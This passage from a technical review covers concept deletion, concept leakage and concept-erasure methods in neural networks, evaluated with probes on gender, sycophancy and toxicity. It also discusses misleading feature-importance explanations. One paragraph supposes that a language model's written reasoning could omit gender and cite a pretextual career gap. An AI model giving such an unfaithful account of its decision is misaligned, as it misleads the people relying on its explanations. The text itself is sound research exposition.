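| With residual path | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Deleting the weight alone gained three percentage points. With rescaling, the edit achieved almost half the gain from fine-tuning, without any new data. In the model with a residual path, it achieved less than a third. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the residual path may still contain information about the dog. The edit does not change the full representation, which the residual path uses, so a dog can still raise the total for "table".

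A second experiment tested whether people could find the harmful concepts themselves. Thirty volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for a class and chose which to delete. They did not know what had changed between the training and test images. On average they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds, and accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%.

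The model with a residual path gained nearly as much from the volunteers' edits, rising from 64.2% to 73.6%. This experiment used a different set of concepts, taken from CLIP's text representations, and perhaps they left less for the residual path to capture. A residual path evidently lets a deleted concept still influence the decision, but how much influence remains varies.

### What the edit guarantees

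The argument for editing readouts is strong. Suppose that the totals depend only on the concept scores, and that a developer sets the weight of score *j* to zero for every class. Changing *s*ⱼ then changes no total, so it cannot change a decision. This guarantee holds for every input, including images unlike any in the training data, whereas the guarantee for linear erasure is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. The developer can verify the readout guarantee by looking at the weights.

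The argument holds only if every path to the decision runs through the edited weights and nobody retrains the readout afterwards. A residual path violates the first condition, and an incomplete edit can too. Setting the weight of "dog" to zero only for the class "table" leaves the dog score in the other classes' totals. Since the classifier compares totals, a dog in the picture may still determine whether it predicts "table".

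Retraining need not restore the problem if the developer chooses the data well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed this in *Last Layer Re-training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) by keeping the network's representation and training a new last layer on data in which the misleading feature was balanced across the classes. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) that networks that depend on a misleading feature also learn the relevant ones but don't rely on them strongly. A new readout can therefore give the relevant features more weight. However, someone has to label the misleading feature in the retraining data.

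Later methods are meant to avoid both the labels and the retraining. Hakemi and colleagues change a single weight. They treat the misleading feature as a class and find the connection that contributes most to recognising it, by measuring how active each connection is for that class and how much the loss changes when its weight changes slightly. They then replace that connection's weight with a value calculated to make the decision boundary perpendicular to its old position. They report that this performs as well as or better than leading methods that intervene during training.

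Even without retraining, setting a concept's weight to zero guarantees only that the readout doesn't use the score labeled with that concept. This removes the concept itself from the readout only if the other scores don't carry the same information.

### Concept leakage

In a post-hoc model, the geometry of the concept vectors shows how they can. Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "leash" both have length one and the angle between them has a cosine of 0.6. The leash vector is then 0.6 times the dog vector plus 0.8 times some perpendicular vector *u*, and so:

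*s*(leash) = 0.6 × *s*(dog) + 0.8 × (*x* · *u*)

If "leash" has a weight of 0.5 for "table", deleting "dog" still leaves 0.3 times the dog score in the total.

Some of this overlap is harmless in itself. Leashes and dogs go together in the world, so even a perfect leash label predicts dogs, and "leash" is a proxy for "dog". Concept leakage is the information in a score beyond what the concept's true label would provide. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of it. Let *C*ᵢ be the true label of concept *i*, *Ĉ*ᵢ the model's score or representation for it, and *Y* the label the model has to predict. Leakage between concepts means that:

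*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ)

Task leakage means that:

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)

Leakage is possible because scores are continuous. Two images may both contain a leash but score 0.88 and 0.93, and the difference can convey something else about them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces this to the training objective, which rewards each representation for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a concept's representation could encode the entire input and still meet the objective.

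To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known factors from the list of concepts and tested whether they could recover them. Let *N* be a withheld factor, *C* the true concept labels and *Z* the model's concept representations. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about *N* that *Z* removes when *C* is already known:

leakage = [*H*(*N* | *C*) − *H*(*N* | *C*, *Z*)] ÷ *H*(*N*)

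They estimated the two bracketed terms by training one small neural network to predict *N* from *C* and another to predict *N* from *C* and *Z*. Like any probes, these networks may miss some of the leakage.

They also built a stricter bottleneck by adding a third term to the training loss, which penalises each concept representation for differing from the one predicted from the concept's true label. The table gives results for Shapes3D and MPI3D, two sets of images of objects with controlled properties; CIFAR-10, photographs in ten classes; and CUB, photographs of 200 bird species.

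| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept bottleneck | Leakage, strictest bottleneck | Accuracy, concept bottleneck | Accuracy, strictest bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

In Shapes3D the task was to name an object's shape, and the withheld factors included wall and floor colour. The named concepts predicted shape poorly, as the 30.1% shows, yet the ordinary bottleneck model was always right, so most of its accuracy must have come from information that the concept names do not describe. The model also retained 20.6% of the information about the object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task, so leakage can occur even when it doesn't help.

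The withheld factors had no scores and therefore no weights. A developer who looked for wall colour in the readout would have found no weight to delete, even though the representations contained wall colour. Deletion has a similar result, because the concept loses its own weight but may remain in the other concepts. Leakage was small on CUB, so deletion might work much better there than on Shapes3D.

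Setting a concept's weight to zero can also remove more than that concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained tiny networks to compress colours into four or five numbers and reconstruct them. They used labels on about 0.09% of the examples to draw red towards the first number. Setting all the weights into and out of that number to zero ruined the reconstruction of red, as intended, but damaged cyan just as badly. Cyan is the complement of red and presumably occupied the negative end of the same scale. In a network trained to keep other colours away from that number, the same edit removed red and left cyan intact. So a weight can be reserved for one concept, at least in a very small network, but this has to be done during training.

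### When leakage may be benign

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that all leakage is bad. He argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. On the bird photographs, a bottleneck model with 22 concepts and very little leakage identified 47.6% of the species. A hybrid that added 500 unnamed numbers to the bottleneck identified 73.3%.

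He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The conditions rest on the assumption that each concept's representation splits into a part aligned with the concept, *C̄*ᵢ, and a residual part, *R*ᵢ. *R* stands for all the residual parts together, *X* for the input, and the subscript −*i* for every concept except *i*.

- **Sufficiency:** *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The residual parts contain everything in the input that helps with the task and is missing from the concept labels.
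- **Localisation:** *I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ). The aligned part adds as much to the prediction, given the rest of the representation, as the true label adds to the other true labels.

These conditions are meant to keep the model correctable. A radiologist who sees that a model has missed a bone spur should be able to set that concept to its true value and get a better diagnosis. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term for the errors the model makes when every concept has its true value. The hybrid trained this way became more accurate as he corrected more of its concepts. It also used the concepts much as the low-leakage model did. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five highest-weighted concepts, compared with 4.45 for two low-leakage models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss term,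 the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the low-leakage model.

Localisation is the more useful condition for someone who wants to delete a concept. If the residual parts duplicated the gender score, that score would add little to them, and the condition would usually fail. But localisation allows proxies, because the comparison on its right-hand side already takes the other true labels as given. Sufficiency may even work against the developer. Suppose a developer leaves gender off the list of concepts because it helps to predict the labels in a biased dataset. Gender then becomes part of the missing information that the residual parts are supposed to supply. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges, without trying to refute it, that leakage may help a model learn misleading shortcuts, with consequences for fairness. He regards this as a general problem of neural networks.

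The conditions are also too weak for their original purpose. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. The final stage of a model learns to use the scores the model produces, including the wrong ones. If a score is corrected but the residual part isn't, the final stage receives a combination that may not have occurred in training, and the error can move elsewhere instead of disappearing.

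Verghese and colleagues looked for this on the bird photographs. They used 80 lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the error slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than before any correction. These increases were generally small. Adding another loss term, which penalises any single correction that worsens the prediction, reduced the share of orders with such an increase to 51.4% and cut the average size of the worst increase by 92.6%. Accuracy before any corrections hardly changed.

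Deleting a concept's weight resembles a partial correction, because it has the same effect on the totals as setting that concept's score to zero for every image and leaving everything else unchanged. The experiments did not test deletion, but they give a reason to measure accuracy again after an edit, even if the edited score was well localised.

### Deleting a concept's interactions

If related scores overlap, a readout may also learn to use them in combination. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, start from the observation that CLIP's scores for related concepts rise and fall together. A cat's "tail" score can be high in a picture that shows only its face. Their readout includes a term for every pair of concepts:

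*C*(*s*) = sum of *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ + sum over pairs of [*b*ⱼₗ min(*s*ⱼ, *s*ₗ) + *d*ⱼₗ max(*s*ⱼ, *s*ₗ)]

The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, and the maximum is high if either is. The weights are zero or positive and add up to one. The model computes several such combinations, eight in most of the experiments, and combines them again in the same way to get a total for each class.

Setting only *a*ⱼ to zero would leave concept *j* in all its pairs. Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore deleted *a*ⱼ and every *b* and *d* that involves *j*, then rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one again. They tested this on two standard datasets with a misleading feature. In Waterbirds, the task is to distinguish water birds from land birds, and the misleading feature is the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the usual task is to recognise blond hair, and the misleading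 feature is gender. Average accuracy can hide low accuracy on one group, such as water birds on land, so they also reported accuracy for the worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 46.5% | 23.9% |
| Concepts excluded before training | 60.3% | 32.2% |
| Concepts and interactions deleted after training | 68.3% | 37.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 53.2% | 37.9% |
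| Group-DRO, which trains for the worst group | 67.3% | 47.2% |

Deleting the concepts after training did about as well as excluding them from the start. Its apparent advantage was within the uncertainty of 10 to 12 percentage points. Unlike the last two methods in the table, it needed no retraining and no labels for individual images, although someone still had to know which concepts were misleading.

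With every gender concept and its interactions deleted, the CelebA model still misclassified 62% of the worst group. Random guessing would misclassify about half of any group, because the task has two possible answers. Part of the reason for the high error may be that blond men are rare in the training data, which makes "not blond" a safe guess for a man. But a model can only treat men differently if something in the remaining scores distinguishes them, and the model that never had gender concepts did no better.

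### Importance weights in explanations

Most classifiers have no named concept scores. For these models, developers often use software that assigns an importance weight to each input feature, and they may take a near-zero weight for gender as a sign that gender plays no part. The weight describes the model's formula, but whether the model treats men and women alike also depends on how the other features differ between them.

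LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of a person's data and records how the model's confidence changes. It then fits a simple linear model to the results and uses that model's weights as the explanation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, describe the usual application to models. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in a set *S* have the person's actual values and the rest come from randomly chosen people in the data. Adding feature *i* changes this by *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*). The Shapley value of *i* is the average change over all the orders in which one could add the features. For a linear model the calculation reduces to:

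Shapley value of *i* = *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ)

An invented example shows why gender can have no importance while "husband" has a lot. A model predicts income with a weight of 2 on "husband" and 0 on "male". Two thirds of the people in the data are men, 60% of the men are husbands, and none of the women are. Husbands therefore make up 40% of the data, and for a husband the Shapley value of "husband" is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. The value of "male" is zero for everyone. Yet the model's average prediction is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 higher for men than for women, entirely because of the weight on "husband".

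In an undergraduate thesis, *FairLay-ML*, Yu (2023) found this pattern in real models that used US census data (the Adult dataset) to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. For the least fair logistic regression, LIME gave gender little weight but ranked "husband" as the second most influential feature. Yu merged the categories "husband" and "wife" and retrained the model. His measure of unfairness, which averages the differences between men and women in true and false positive rates, fell from 0.120 to 0.057, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. The same change hardly helped a decision tree, whose unfairness went from 0.070 to 0.067, although LIME had singled out "husband" there too.

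*Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2023) reports a similar result for a different type of model trained on the same data. Marital status and relationship had the largest Shapley values, and sex and race had small ones. For one randomly chosen person, the value for sex was close to zero, but a second analysis that also used the associations between features attributed considerable bias to sex.

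Begley and colleagues retrained a classifier on the census data with a penalty on the influence of sex, using a method by Dimanov and colleagues, until its output no longer depended on that feature. The retrained model made the same prediction as the original for more than 98% of the people in the test data. The difference between the rates at which it predicted high incomes for men and for women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The Shapley values of marital status and relationship rose as the model replaced sex with these proxies.

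One proposed method uses Shapley values to divide the unfairness itself among the features, instead of the prediction. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the groups' average outputs. Unfairness can still shift from sex to marital status, but the sum changes only if that difference does. Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

A language model's written reasoning may omit gender, but this is no better evidence than a weight of zero that gender didn't affect the decision. The model could reject an applicant and cite a career gap that it would not have counted against someone of another gender. Swapping the applicant's gender, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did in the biographies, could reveal this.

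In *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) simulated data in which the source of the unfairness was known. The data had a sensitive feature and a second feature that matched it 90% of the time. The correct label depended only on the second feature, which predicted it with 70% accuracy. Their classifier used attention weights, which determine how much each input contributes to the representation. Setting the sensitive feature's attention weight to zero barely changed fairness or accuracy. Doing the same to the second feature greatly reduced bias and accuracy. The two features are related as *a* and *b* were in the two-number illustration, so the second can stand in for the first.

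However, the same method worked well on real text. Mehrabi and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish nurses from dentists in the Bias in Bios data, leaving the gendered words in. After training, they reduced the attention weights on those words. The TPR gap fell from 0.19 to 0.03 for nurses and from 0.05 to 0.02 for dentists, while accuracy dropped from 95.8% to 95.1%. When they instead deleted the gendered words and trained a new classifier, the gap for nurses was 0.06 and accuracy was 94.6%.

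The edited classifier probably did better because it had learned to rely on explicit words like *she*, and nobody retrained it after those words lost their influence. The classifier that never saw them had to find other evidence during training, and some of that evidence would have been proxies. The two results for nurses are close relative to the variation between training runs, so their ranking is uncertain. But the fall from 0.19 is large, and it occurred when a readout edit should work best, with the bias concentrated in a few identifiable inputs and no further training.

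## What probes find after erasure

Unlike setting a weight to zero, erasure changes the representation, so researchers usually check it by training new probes on the result. Linear probes such as logistic regression should fail if the class means are equal. How well nonlinear probes do mostly has to be tested by experiment.

### Words keep their neighbours

In an early check of this kind, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender from word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract a gender direction from the vectors. Zhao and colleagues (2018) train new vectors with a loss that pushes gender into the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. Both methods greatly reduce a word's projection on the gender direction.

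Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words, judged by the original vectors, and left out words like *mother* that refer to a gender. They sorted these words into two groups with k-means clustering, which uses distances between vectors and no labels. They also trained a support vector machine with curved boundaries on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in either test.

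| Method | Clusters match gender, ordinary vectors | Clusters match gender, edited vectors | Classifier accuracy, ordinary vectors | Classifier accuracy, edited vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender direction subtracted | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Gender number dropped | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The bias is still detectable because subtracting one direction barely changes the distances between most pairs of words. After the edit, *nurse* is no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, which also leaned female. To measure this, Gonen and Goldberg counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours. The correlation between this count and the word's original bias was 0.74 before the subtraction and 0.69 after it. For the other method, the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

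These tests used the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, so the percentages would presumably be lower for typical words. They also don't show whether the remaining information was nonlinear, because both methods targeted a single direction and a linear probe might have found gender in the others. INLP provides better evidence of nonlinear information. It deletes directions until linear probes fail, yet a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time.

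### Adversaries that lose only during training

Another approach trains the network together with an adversary, a second model trained to predict a protected attribute such as gender from the network's representation. The network is trained both to do its own task and to make the adversary fail, typically by reversing the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the network. Even if the adversary ends up predicting no better than chance, the representation may still encode the attribute.

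Elazar and Goldberg tested this conclusion in 2018 on writers' demographic attributes. According to Simai and colleagues, they found that new classifiers trained after adversarial training could still recover the attribute. This is probably because the adversary had to learn from a representation that kept changing to defeat it, while the new classifiers learned from a fixed one.

Researchers should therefore test erasure by freezing the representation and training a new probe from scratch, as *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) still does. Later methods have also done poorly on this test. Akbari and colleagues applied it to versions of BERT fine-tuned on three datasets. Even after the best of the older erasers, which included an adversarial one, the probe predicted the protected attribute with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above the majority baseline.

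### Nonlinear probes after linear erasure

The broadest set of results for linear erasers comes from Avitan and colleagues. They took representations from the middle layer of 13 open-weight language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and erased one of three concepts: gender in the Bias in Bios data, sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), or a safety label on chatbot responses. They then trained a small neural network to predict the erased concept. The table gives its average accuracy over the 13 models.

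| Concept | Majority baseline | After LEACE | After LEACE and variance step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

LEACE gives the classes equal means, but one class may still be more spread out than the other in some direction. A nonlinear probe can detect this from how far a vector lies from the centre. In the variance step, Avitan and colleagues therefore deleted the two directions in which the classes' variances differed most. This was nearly always enough for sycophancy. In Mistral-7B, for example, the probe's accuracy fell from 92.0% to the baseline of 55.1%. Most of the gender information left after LEACE survived, so it must have depended on more than the mean and those two directions.

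INLP did a little better than LEACE, probably because it deletes more directions. Across all models and concepts, the nonlinear probe's accuracy averaged about 14 percentage points above the baseline after INLP and 18.6 after LEACE. Results varied greatly between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe predicted gender with 88.9% accuracy after LEACE and about 86% after INLP, against a 53.9% baseline.

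Avitan and colleagues did not test RLACE, a linear eraser that trains a projection and a predictor against each other, but *Kernelized Concept Erasure* includes a version of it as the linear case of a more general method. After this erasure on GloVe word vectors, a linear probe scored 54%, where chance is about 50%, and a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97%.

The theorems left open whether real representations resemble normal distributions, for which equal means and variances are enough to erase a concept. These results show that, for gender, they mostly don't.

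### Why kernelized erasure did not transfer

A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors as if it had first expanded each one into a longer list of features. For a vector of two numbers, a degree-2 polynomial kernel corresponds to six features: the two numbers, their squares, their product and a constant. A straight boundary between the expanded lists corresponds to a curved boundary between the original vectors.

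*Kernelized Concept Erasure* expands the vectors into features with a chosen kernel, then uses the RLACE game to delete the one direction from which a linear predictor could best recover gender. Other software needs ordinary vectors rather than these edited features, so the researchers train a small neural network to adjust the original vectors until their features resemble the edited ones.

Before the edit, classifiers predicted gender with over 99% accuracy using any of the kernels. Afterwards, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the edit averaged 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels. This partial protection disappeared when the researchers changed the probe. A polynomial probe with different settings scored 98% on vectors protected by a polynomial kernel. The small neural network scored 97% whichever kernel they had used for the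 edit, and combining several kernels did not help.

To see how this can happen, suppose the representation is a single number *x*. For women, *x* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For men, it is 0 three quarters of the time, and +2 or −2 one eighth of the time each. The average of *x* is 0 in both groups, and the average of *x*² is 1 in both. The features of a degree-2 polynomial kernel are *x*, *x*² and a constant, so by the theorem on equal means, a logistic regression on these features learns nothing about gender. Yet a rule that predicts "woman" when *x* is +1 or −1 and "man" otherwise is always right. A degree-4 kernel would also detect the difference, because the average of *x*⁴ is 1 for women and 4 for men.

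Changing a kernel's type or settings changes the list of features, so deleting a direction from one list need not affect the others. Akbari and colleagues add that even within the chosen list, deletion stops only linear predictors, and a nonlinear predictor using the same features may still find the concept. Deleting directions would be enough if the features were roughly normally distributed, but there is no general reason to expect that.

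The word vectors improved on a different measure, which compares how strongly men's and women's names are associated with words for science and for the arts. The score fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel, including the linear one, so by this measure all the erasers worked about equally well. But the measure does not detect the remaining gender information, which a small neural network could still recover almost perfectly.

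### Matching whole distributions

More recent erasers try to give the representations the same distribution in every class, so that no probe could predict the class from them. The difficulty is estimating the difference between two distributions from a sample of high-dimensional vectors.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) in their method, LEOPARD. With a kernel as the measure of similarity, it is, for gender:

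MMD² = average similarity between two women's biographies + average similarity between two men's − 2 × average similarity between a woman's and a man's

If the two groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD searches for an orthogonal projection that makes MMD small, and the user decides how many dimensions to keep. The best version first applies a form of LEACE, because minimising MMD alone tended to leave some of the linear signal.

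BERT's representations of the biographies have 768 dimensions. Gender accuracy was originally 99.4%, against a baseline of 53.5%. When LEOPARD kept 150 dimensions, a nonlinear probe predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. When LEOPARD kept only 50 dimensions, both accuracies fell to 54.1%. If a concept is encoded nonlinearly across many directions, a projection has to delete all of them to remove it, along with whatever else they carry.

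Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured how hard it was for a probe to learn gender from the representation, using description length, which is higher when the labels are harder to learn. By this measure, an older method called FaRM erased more than LEOPARD did, although the probe's final accuracy was higher after FaRM, at 58.8%. Which method ranks higher can therefore depend on whether one uses description length or final accuracy.

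Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, replaces the projection with a trained network and uses a related measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Suppose there are *n* biographies. Let *K* be a table of the similarities between every pair of representations, *L* a similar table for the gender labels, and *H* a matrix that subtracts averages. The estimate is:

HSIC = trace(*KHLH*) ÷ *n*²

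The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In effect, the formula measures whether pairs of biographies with similar representations also tend to have the same gender label. With suitable kernels, the true value is zero only if the representation and gender are independent.

Each iteration of Obliviator has two steps. The first trains a small network to transform the representation so that its HSIC with gender falls while its HSIC with the original representation, and with profession labels if available, stays high. The second selects functions of the network's output that covary strongly with the content worth keeping and have zero covariance with gender. The values of these functions become the input for the next iteration. This goal is harder to meet than deleting a direction from one list of features, because a probe must be unable to recover gender by applying any smooth function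 to the output.

With this method, Akbari and colleagues reduced probe accuracy to about the majority baseline on all their datasets. On BERT's representations, without profession labels, this took 483 seconds. Gender accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70% in the first 22 seconds, but the final drop from 60% to the baseline took 324 seconds.

The amount of useful information that erasure removes depends on the data as well as the method. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues erased race, as indicated by dialect, from representations of happy and sad tweets. When both dialects were equally common in each mood, reducing race accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. They then skewed the data so that 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the sad tweets were in the other. The same degree of erasure then lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%. They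 attribute this larger drop to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimated relationship between race and sentiment. But sentiment is correlated with race in such data, so even a perfect eraser would have to remove some information about sentiment.

### Reconstructing everything else

Simai and colleagues also use HSIC to measure dependence on the concept, but they preserve the rest of the representation by requiring a decoder to reconstruct the original from the erased version and the true concept label. They argue that keeping HSIC with the original high, as Obliviator does, can favour whatever content the kernel registers most strongly, whereas reconstruction requires all of the content. The erased version is a list of 512 numbers, and the method is trained without profession labels.

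To measure leakage, they trained networks with five hidden layers to predict gender from the erased representations. Always guessing the majority gender would be right 53.7% of the time. The table compares the two methods at roughly equal accuracy in predicting gender. The ranges for Obliviator cover the versions with and without profession labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
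|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

The advantage over Obliviator is large and occurs with every model. Training was also faster. On BERT's representations, the longest runs took about 9 minutes, compared with an estimated 25 minutes for 15 iterations of Obliviator on the same hardware. But the method did not remove gender completely, leaving a small leak on BERT, at two percentage points above the baseline, and a substantial one on LLaMA, at nine points. Because the high profession accuracy on LLaMA was measured with that much gender information remaining, it is weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost under full erasure.

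The gender accuracies are the highest of three probes, which guards against one probe training badly. But for each method, Simai and colleagues trained the eraser five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a developer who trains it once should expect a somewhat worse result.

### Keeping edits close to natural representations

Avitan and colleagues hypothesize that a network's representations of real inputs probably occupy only a small, curved region of the available space. An eraser that pushes vectors out of this region may disrupt many kinds of unmeasured content. Their method, MANCE, therefore restricts edits to directions in which natural representations vary.

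The procedure repeats the following steps for 60 rounds:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept, or reuse the last one, since retraining happens only every eight rounds.
2. For each vector, find the direction in which a small change would most affect the probe's output.
3. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited representations and work out the main directions in which they differ from one another.
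4. Keep only the part of the edit that lies along those directions, with more weight on the ones in which the neighbours vary most.
5. Move the vector by no more than a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and the variance step described above. When profession accuracy was allowed to fall by at most five percentage points, MANCE++ brought the gender probe to the baseline on 12 of the 13 language models, and profession accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on average. Obliviator did not reach the gender baseline on any model within the same limit. When Avitan and colleagues let the edits point in any direction, average leakage over the three concepts rose to between 6 and 10 points. This supports the idea that staying near natural representations helps erasure, at least as measured by their probes.

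MANCE took about eight minutes on a representative case, while LEACE, which uses a formula, took four seconds. MANCE also has to keep the natural representations available, because it must find a new input's neighbours among them to edit that input.

MANCE's loss of 1.4 points is not comparable with the losses of 15 points or more reported for other methods. Avitan and colleagues used a sample of 12,000 biographies, 7,200 of them for training, and trained each probe for at most 200 steps. Simai and colleagues used deeper probes and trained them for up to 200 passes through the data. Avitan and colleagues ran their probe after each round of erasure and reported the round in which it came closest to the baseline on the test data. Choosing from 60 rounds in this way favours those in which the probe happened to train badly. They acknowledge that their results depend on a fixed probe procedure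 and don't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

### When a probe fails

One of the paper's results suggests that the probe sometimes missed gender information that was present. For Gemma-3-12B, the probe's accuracy was 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the majority baseline, but 60.6% after the variance step, which only deletes further directions. Deleting directions cannot add information about gender, so the representation must have contained at least as much of it after LEACE. The probe trained after LEACE had probably learned to give the same answer for every biography.

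Akbari and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested a simpler eraser, a single network with four hidden layers and none of Obliviator's repeated steps. Their neural-network probes predicted gender from its output no better than chance, which would usually count as successful erasure. But a support vector machine scored about 80%, and the neural-network probes did too after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the probes. The output still contained the gender information, which the neural networks had at first failed to learn.

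The main experiments therefore report the highest accuracy from ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines with different settings). The researchers also measured accuracy on the training data. A flexible probe can usually memorise its training examples if the classes are separable, so low training accuracy is better evidence that the classes overlap than low test accuracy alone. This check is limited because a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise almost any finite set of long vectors, whether or not they contain information that helps it classify new cases.

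The warning is relevant to Simai and colleagues, whose eraser is also a network trained in one stage and whose main figures come from neural-network probes. They ran additional probes and a permutation test, which compares the measured dependence with the dependence after shuffling the concept labels. They report that dependence tests on held-out data support their results. These tests don't rely on any one classifier learning successfully, but they depend on the choice of kernel and can miss a weak relationship in a limited sample.

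A probe may also fail because an edit has reversibly disguised the concept. Simai and colleagues showed this for toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B, using a method that shifts and rescales the representations of toxic prompts to match the mean and covariance of the non-toxic ones. New probes predicted the original toxicity with 86.8% accuracy before the edit and 71.3% after it, where chance was 50%. When the researchers reversed the edit with a formula, probes scored 84.9%. Anyone who knows which edit the developer used could do the same, so an evaluation against outside attackers should include probes that exploit this knowledge. LEACE is safer in this respect because its projection maps different vectors to the same point, so it cannot be undone exactly.

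### When a probe succeeds

High accuracy is easier to interpret, since it proves that the representation contains information that predicts the concept. But as Kumar, Tan and Sharma warned in 2022, the probe may rely on features correlated with the concept rather than on the concept itself.

In the biographies, for example, most surgeons are men, so a probe that could recognise only professions would still predict gender better than a constant guess. In the toxicity experiment, Simai and colleagues found that a prompt's topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. An eraser that left the topic intact therefore could not lower a good toxicity probe's accuracy below that figure, even if it removed everything else related to toxicity.

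The majority baseline is therefore not always the right target. If the developer wants to keep professions recognisable, the relevant comparison is how well profession alone predicts gender. A probe that does better than this has detected something more, such as a pronoun or a first name. A probe that only matches it may have detected just the profession, but a matching score doesn't show that nothing else is left. After the invertible edit described above, the probe scored almost exactly what topic alone would give, yet undoing the edit showed that more than topic remained.

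Correlated features also affect erasure, because INLP and MANCE both use a probe to decide what to change. If a gender probe relies partly on profession, the eraser will remove some information about profession, and the probe's accuracy will fall as though the eraser had removed gender. Measuring profession accuracy before and after erasure, as most of these studies do, detects this loss for profession but not for features that nobody has labelled.

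Finally, a successful probe does not show that the model uses the concept. The probe is trained on thousands of gender labels and can pick out any pattern that helps predict them, however faint. The profession readout was trained on different labels and may give that pattern no weight. The 88.9% gender accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B after LEACE therefore shows that a probe trained on gender labels can still predict gender, but not whether a profession classifier using the same representations would treat women and men differently.

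## Whether decisions become less biased

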